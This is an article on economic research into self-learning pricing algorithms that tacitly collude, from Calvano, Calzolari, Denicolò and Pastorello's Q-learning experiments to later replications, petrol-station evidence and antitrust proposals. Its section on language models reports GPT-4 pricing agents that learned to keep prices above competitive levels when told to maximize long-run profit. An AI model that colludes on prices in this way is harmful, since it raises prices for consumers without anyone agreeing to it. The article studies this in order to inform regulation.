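Denicolò does not seem to have explained publicly why he took up pricing algorithms. Judging by the co-authors, subject and dates, the project seems to have grown out of his work with Calzolari. By 2018 the two had been publishing together on pricing and antitrust for almost a decade. Emilio Calvano and Sergio Pastorello, who joined them, were also at Bologna, and Calvano had commented on the demand-boost paper. The four wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2018), which appeared as a CEPR discussion paper in December 2018.

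Calvano also had a post at the Toulouse School of Economics, and the paper acknowledges financial support from the school's Digital Chair initiative. The demand-boost paper's acknowledgements list no funder but include thanks to seminar audiences at the European Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

Competition agencies were already worried about algorithms. Margrethe Vestager, then the European competition commissioner, gave a speech on algorithms and competition in Berlin in March 2017. According to his CV, Calzolari spoke on exclusive dealing at the Commission's competition department the same month. The OECD held a round table on algorithms and collusion that June, and Canada's Competition Bureau raised the issue in a discussion paper in September. In autumn 2018 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published a paper on pricing algorithms, and the US Federal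 Trade Commission held hearings on algorithms and artificial intelligence.

Airlines had used pricing software for decades, but it followed rules set by programmers. Newer programs could learn a strategy by trial and error. Automated pricing was also spreading to small sellers. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. The fear was tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without communicating because each expects the others to punish a price cut. Tacit collusion is generally legal in the US and Europe, partly because authorities have thought it very hard to achieve. If software made it easy, the law might need to change.

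The group surveyed the legal, economic and computer science research in *Algorithmic Pricing* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019) and asked whether the traditional tools against collusion would still be adequate. The evidence on algorithmic collusion was thin. One theoretical paper had shown that algorithms would inevitably collude, but only if each could periodically decode the others while the others stayed unchanged, an assumption the 2018 paper calls "somewhat far-fetched". Earlier simulations had produced high prices or low output, but the researchers had mostly examined outcomes rather than the strategies behind them.

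That left open a simpler explanation, that the programs had not learned to compete. Two programs that both charge €7 for water may never have discovered that €6.90 would win the whole market. If so, better software would bring prices down, and authorities would not need to intervene. In a 2008 simulation of firms choosing quantities, programs that could remember past moves restricted output slightly less than programs that could not, although collusion is impossible without memory. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To distinguish collusion from such a failure, researchers had to make one program cut its price and observe how the other responded.

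## Pricing algorithms that learn to collude, 2018–2026

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello included that test in their 2020 experiment. They put two self-learning pricing programs into a simulated market and ran the test once both programs' strategies had stopped changing.

### How the experiment works

The experiment has no currency, but it can be illustrated with two brands of bottled water that each cost €1 to make. Customers differ in which brand they prefer, and more of them buy neither as prices rise. If the firms compete for a single period, both charge about €1.47 in the Nash equilibrium, and each earns 22.3 cents per potential customer. A monopolist that owned both brands would charge about €1.92 and earn 33.7 cents per potential customer on each brand.

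Each firm leaves its pricing to a program that uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. The program can charge one of 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below €1.47 to slightly above €1.92. It stores only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation, it estimates the total current and future profit from charging each price, and keeps these estimates in a table of 3,375 cells. The program starts with no information about the market, has no instruction to cooperate and cannot communicate with its rival.

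After each period it revises one cell, the one for the situation *s* it was in and the price *a* it charged:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s′*)]

Here π is the profit the algorithm has just earned, and max *Q*(*s′*) is the highest estimate in the new situation *s′*. The discount factor δ, set at 0.95, makes future profit count slightly less than present profit. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main example, determines how far new experience shifts the old estimate.

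Suppose a cell contains €5.00, the program earns 32 cents, and the best cell in the new situation contains €6.00. The latest experience is worth 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.00 = €6.02, so the cell rises to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 6.02 = €5.15. Because the formula includes the value of the next situation, a price cut that provokes retaliation ends up with a low estimate even if it is profitable at first.

The program must also try prices that look bad to learn what they earn. It picks prices at random at first, then less and less often. In the main example, it picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues ended a session once both programs' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

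### High prices and price wars

The four economists measured the results by the profit gain, which shows how far average profit π lies between the competitive level πN and the monopoly level πM:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

In the water market, a Δ of 85% means each firm earns 22.3 + 0.85 × (33.7 − 22.3) = 32 cents per potential customer. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and Δ was always between 70% and 90%. They then kept the settings of the main example and changed the market.

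| Market | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with half the other's costs | 76% |
| Two firms, demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| Two firms, 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | under 60% |

Collusion weakened with more firms, as theory predicts, but four programs still earned more than half of the possible extra profit. In early laboratory experiments with people, groups of four or more sellers almost never colluded, although some later experiments found levels of collusion closer to the programs'.

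The forced price cut shows that the programs had not simply failed to learn to compete. In a session where both programs have settled at €1.78, each earns 32.3 cents per period. If one is forced to drop to about €1.61, it earns 35.5 cents in that period. In the next period its rival drops to about €1.54, the first program, now free to choose again, also stays low, and both earn about 25 cents. The cut therefore gains the first program about 3 cents in one period and loses it about 7 in the next, with more losses to follow. Prices rise again gradually, and the price war usually ends after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price ended up worse off.

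The response to small price cuts is even better evidence of punishment. After a small cut, both programs charged even less in the next period before returning to the old price. Programs that simply drifted back to their usual prices would not do this.

Calvano and colleagues also tested the programs without the conditions that collusion needs. When they made the programs discount future profits much more heavily (δ = 0.35), Δ fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could explain up to 12 of those 16 points. Programs without memory also priced almost competitively, unlike those in the 2008 simulation.

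### Slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

The programs learn slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change every hour and about eight years if they change every five minutes. Profits begin to rise well before the programs settle, but Calvano and colleagues left the time scale as an open issue.

Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but the programs would then face unfamiliar rivals. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below 85% in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Trained programs therefore still have to learn to coordinate with each new rival, but they learn faster.

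Another limit of the baseline experiment is that each program sees its rival's exact price. In many markets a seller sees only its own sales, and cannot tell whether poor sales are due to weak demand or a rival's secret discount. The same four economists studied this case in 2021. The programs still learned to collude when they saw only an imperfect signal of each other's prices, according to *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Denicolò co-wrote.

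### Genuine or spurious?

The main objection is that this kind of program can arrive at high prices by mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021) compared programs that learn only from the price they charged, as Q-learning normally does, with programs that also calculate what other prices would have earned. They first set both kinds to maximize only current profit. The better-informed programs priced competitively, but the others could end up close to the monopoly price. Later retaliation could not reduce current profit, so those programs should have undercut their rivals. The same failure might have produced the high prices in the 2020 experiment.

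Denicolò and his three co-authors replied within months in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021). Denicolò was the corresponding author of the journal version, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023). The four economists traced the mistake to the way the programs explore. Asker and colleagues' programs begin with inflated estimates of what every price will earn and always choose the price with the highest estimate. Each price earns less than estimated, so the program lowers that estimate and tries another price, until its estimates match what it actually earns. After that, it may never return to a price whose estimate it has lowered, even if its rival's behavior has changed and undercutting would now be profitable. The 2020 programs instead explore at random.

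To test this explanation, the four simulated both kinds of exploration in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. Without memory, the programs with inflated estimates kept prices well above cost, while those that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. When the programs could remember the last prices and gave enough weight to future profits, those that explored at random earned more than 80% of monopoly profit and punished price cuts.

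This is a good answer for the 2020 experiment, because the same programs compete when collusion is impossible and collude when it is possible. It does not show how firms' actual software explores. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that building simple economic reasoning into the programs changes their prices significantly. The 2023 reply accepts that better-informed programs are less prone to the mistake, but notes that they can also collude genuinely when the market allows it.

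Enough random exploration also prevents Q-learning programs from colluding, according to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). In the 2020 experiment, exploration had almost stopped by the time the programs settled. The survey also finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

Other researchers had noticed that the 2020 programs punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it. In their 2023 reply, Denicolò and his co-authors still counted this as genuine collusion, because some textbook collusive strategies do the same, but they could not explain why the programs would learn it by trial and error.

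### Replication and faster programs

Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, replicated the original results by translating the Fortran code into Python, again finding profit gains of 70–90% and temporary price wars. The replication makes a programming error unlikely, but it relies on the same assumptions about the market.

Denicolò and his co-authors had guessed in 2020 that more advanced programs would learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), Frick tested this idea in the same market with programs that use neural networks. These programs can charge any price within a range, and what they learn about one price also changes their estimates for similar prices. Some learned to collude within about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly pricing.

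The faster programs were also much less reliable. The average profit gain was about 30%, and a forced price cut was unprofitable in only 36% of tests, compared with more than 95% for Q-learning. Even the 36% is hard to interpret, because a firm that already charges nearly the competitive price has little to gain from a cut. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, the figure was 41%. Frick found better evidence in the sessions where a cut was unprofitable after 50,000 periods, which included programs that kept prices high and punished cuts. When a cut was profitable, it usually added less than 1% to profit.

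Other learning methods may not collude at all. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) set seven standard methods against each other in a market with identical products. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, one of the seven methods, 20 ended near the competitive price, though some took millions of periods to get there. Q-learning was not among the seven, so this does not contradict the 2020 result, but it suggests that the result may not apply to learning programs in general.

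### Language models

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, largely remove the problem of speed because they need no training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the 2020 market and told them in plain language to maximize long-run profit. Within 300 periods, or less than two weeks if prices are set hourly, the agents were pricing above the competitive level. The result also held with GPT-5.2.

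Small changes in the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices. Agents told not to take actions that "undermine profitability" earned close to monopoly profits. When the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into the notes that an agent passes from one period to the next, the agent set higher prices. Concern about price wars probably explains only part of the high prices, since just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned them.

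Prices also depend on how a firm uses the model. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high, even when the products were identical. Agents that saw only summaries, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 or 50 periods, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other.

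Denicolò's students have also worked on these questions. The University of Bologna's undated list of master's dissertations he has supervised includes *Pricing through Large Language Models and the Risk of Collusion* and another that applies Q-learning to firms that meet in several markets, where a price cut in one could bring retaliation in all of them. Frick thanks Denicolò and his three co-authors for comments on drafts of the 2026 article.

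### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as a jump from five price changes a day to ten. Well-run stations might both adopt early and earn more anyway. To separate the software's effect from that of good management, they used adoption by each brand's headquarters, which should not depend on how well a particular station is run.

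Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all the stations adopted. Better demand prediction should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. In the 2020 working paper, the rise was about 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted, and it began only about a year after adoption, a delay consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

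However, a year of hourly price changes is fewer than 9,000 periods, far too few for the 2020 programs to learn from scratch. The petrol software may learn faster or start from past data, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly how it works. Rival stations may also have bought the same program. The study is good evidence that pricing software can raise prices, but weaker evidence that independent programs taught themselves to collude.

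### Testing the software instead of looking for a conspiracy

Courts normally prove collusion through communication, such as emails or meetings, because they cannot observe managers' intentions and high prices alone can have innocent causes. Programs that learn to collude on their own leave no such messages. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) proposed in the *Science* article *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* that the law should examine the programs' pricing rules instead. Denicolò was the corresponding author, and the economist Joseph Harrington joined the original four.

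Investigators can run a pricing program in a simulated market, force a rival's price down and observe the response, which they cannot do with a manager. The five authors suggested looking for retaliation, for prices that move together, and for stronger reactions to price cuts than to price rises. Computer scientists would then try to stop programs from learning rules that produce this behavior. Legislators or courts could ban certain pricing algorithms or make firms legally responsible for what their programs learn. The authors acknowledged that a workable test would be difficult to design and that courts might not accept the technical evidence.

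Later research reveals a gap in the proposal. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a market in which one seller uses a learning program that would price competitively against a copy of itself. The other seller draws its prices at random from a fixed probability distribution, whatever its rival does. Prices can still end up above the competitive level, both sellers profit, and neither gains by switching to another program. A test that looks only for retaliation would miss this. Language models complicate testing further, because an auditor would need to examine the instructions and data the firm gives the model as well as the model.

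Online marketplaces, as well as antitrust law, may be able to curb collusion. The 2021 survey describes simulations in which a marketplace helped to do this by showing customers more of the products whose sellers had cut their prices. Such policies could also raise the marketplace's own profits.

When Denicolò and his co-authors wrote the survey, collusion of this kind broke no competition law, although the European Commission was discussing a new power that would have covered it. In April 2026, Stanford Computational Antitrust, a research project, still described it as an open question how regulators should deal with collusion without a documented agreement. By then, US enforcers had begun to ask more of companies. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, whom Fish and colleagues quote, said in 2026 that a firm has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology.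 "'The model did it' is not compliance," he added. His speech did not change the law, but his position is close to the *Science* paper's idea of holding firms responsible for what their programs learn.
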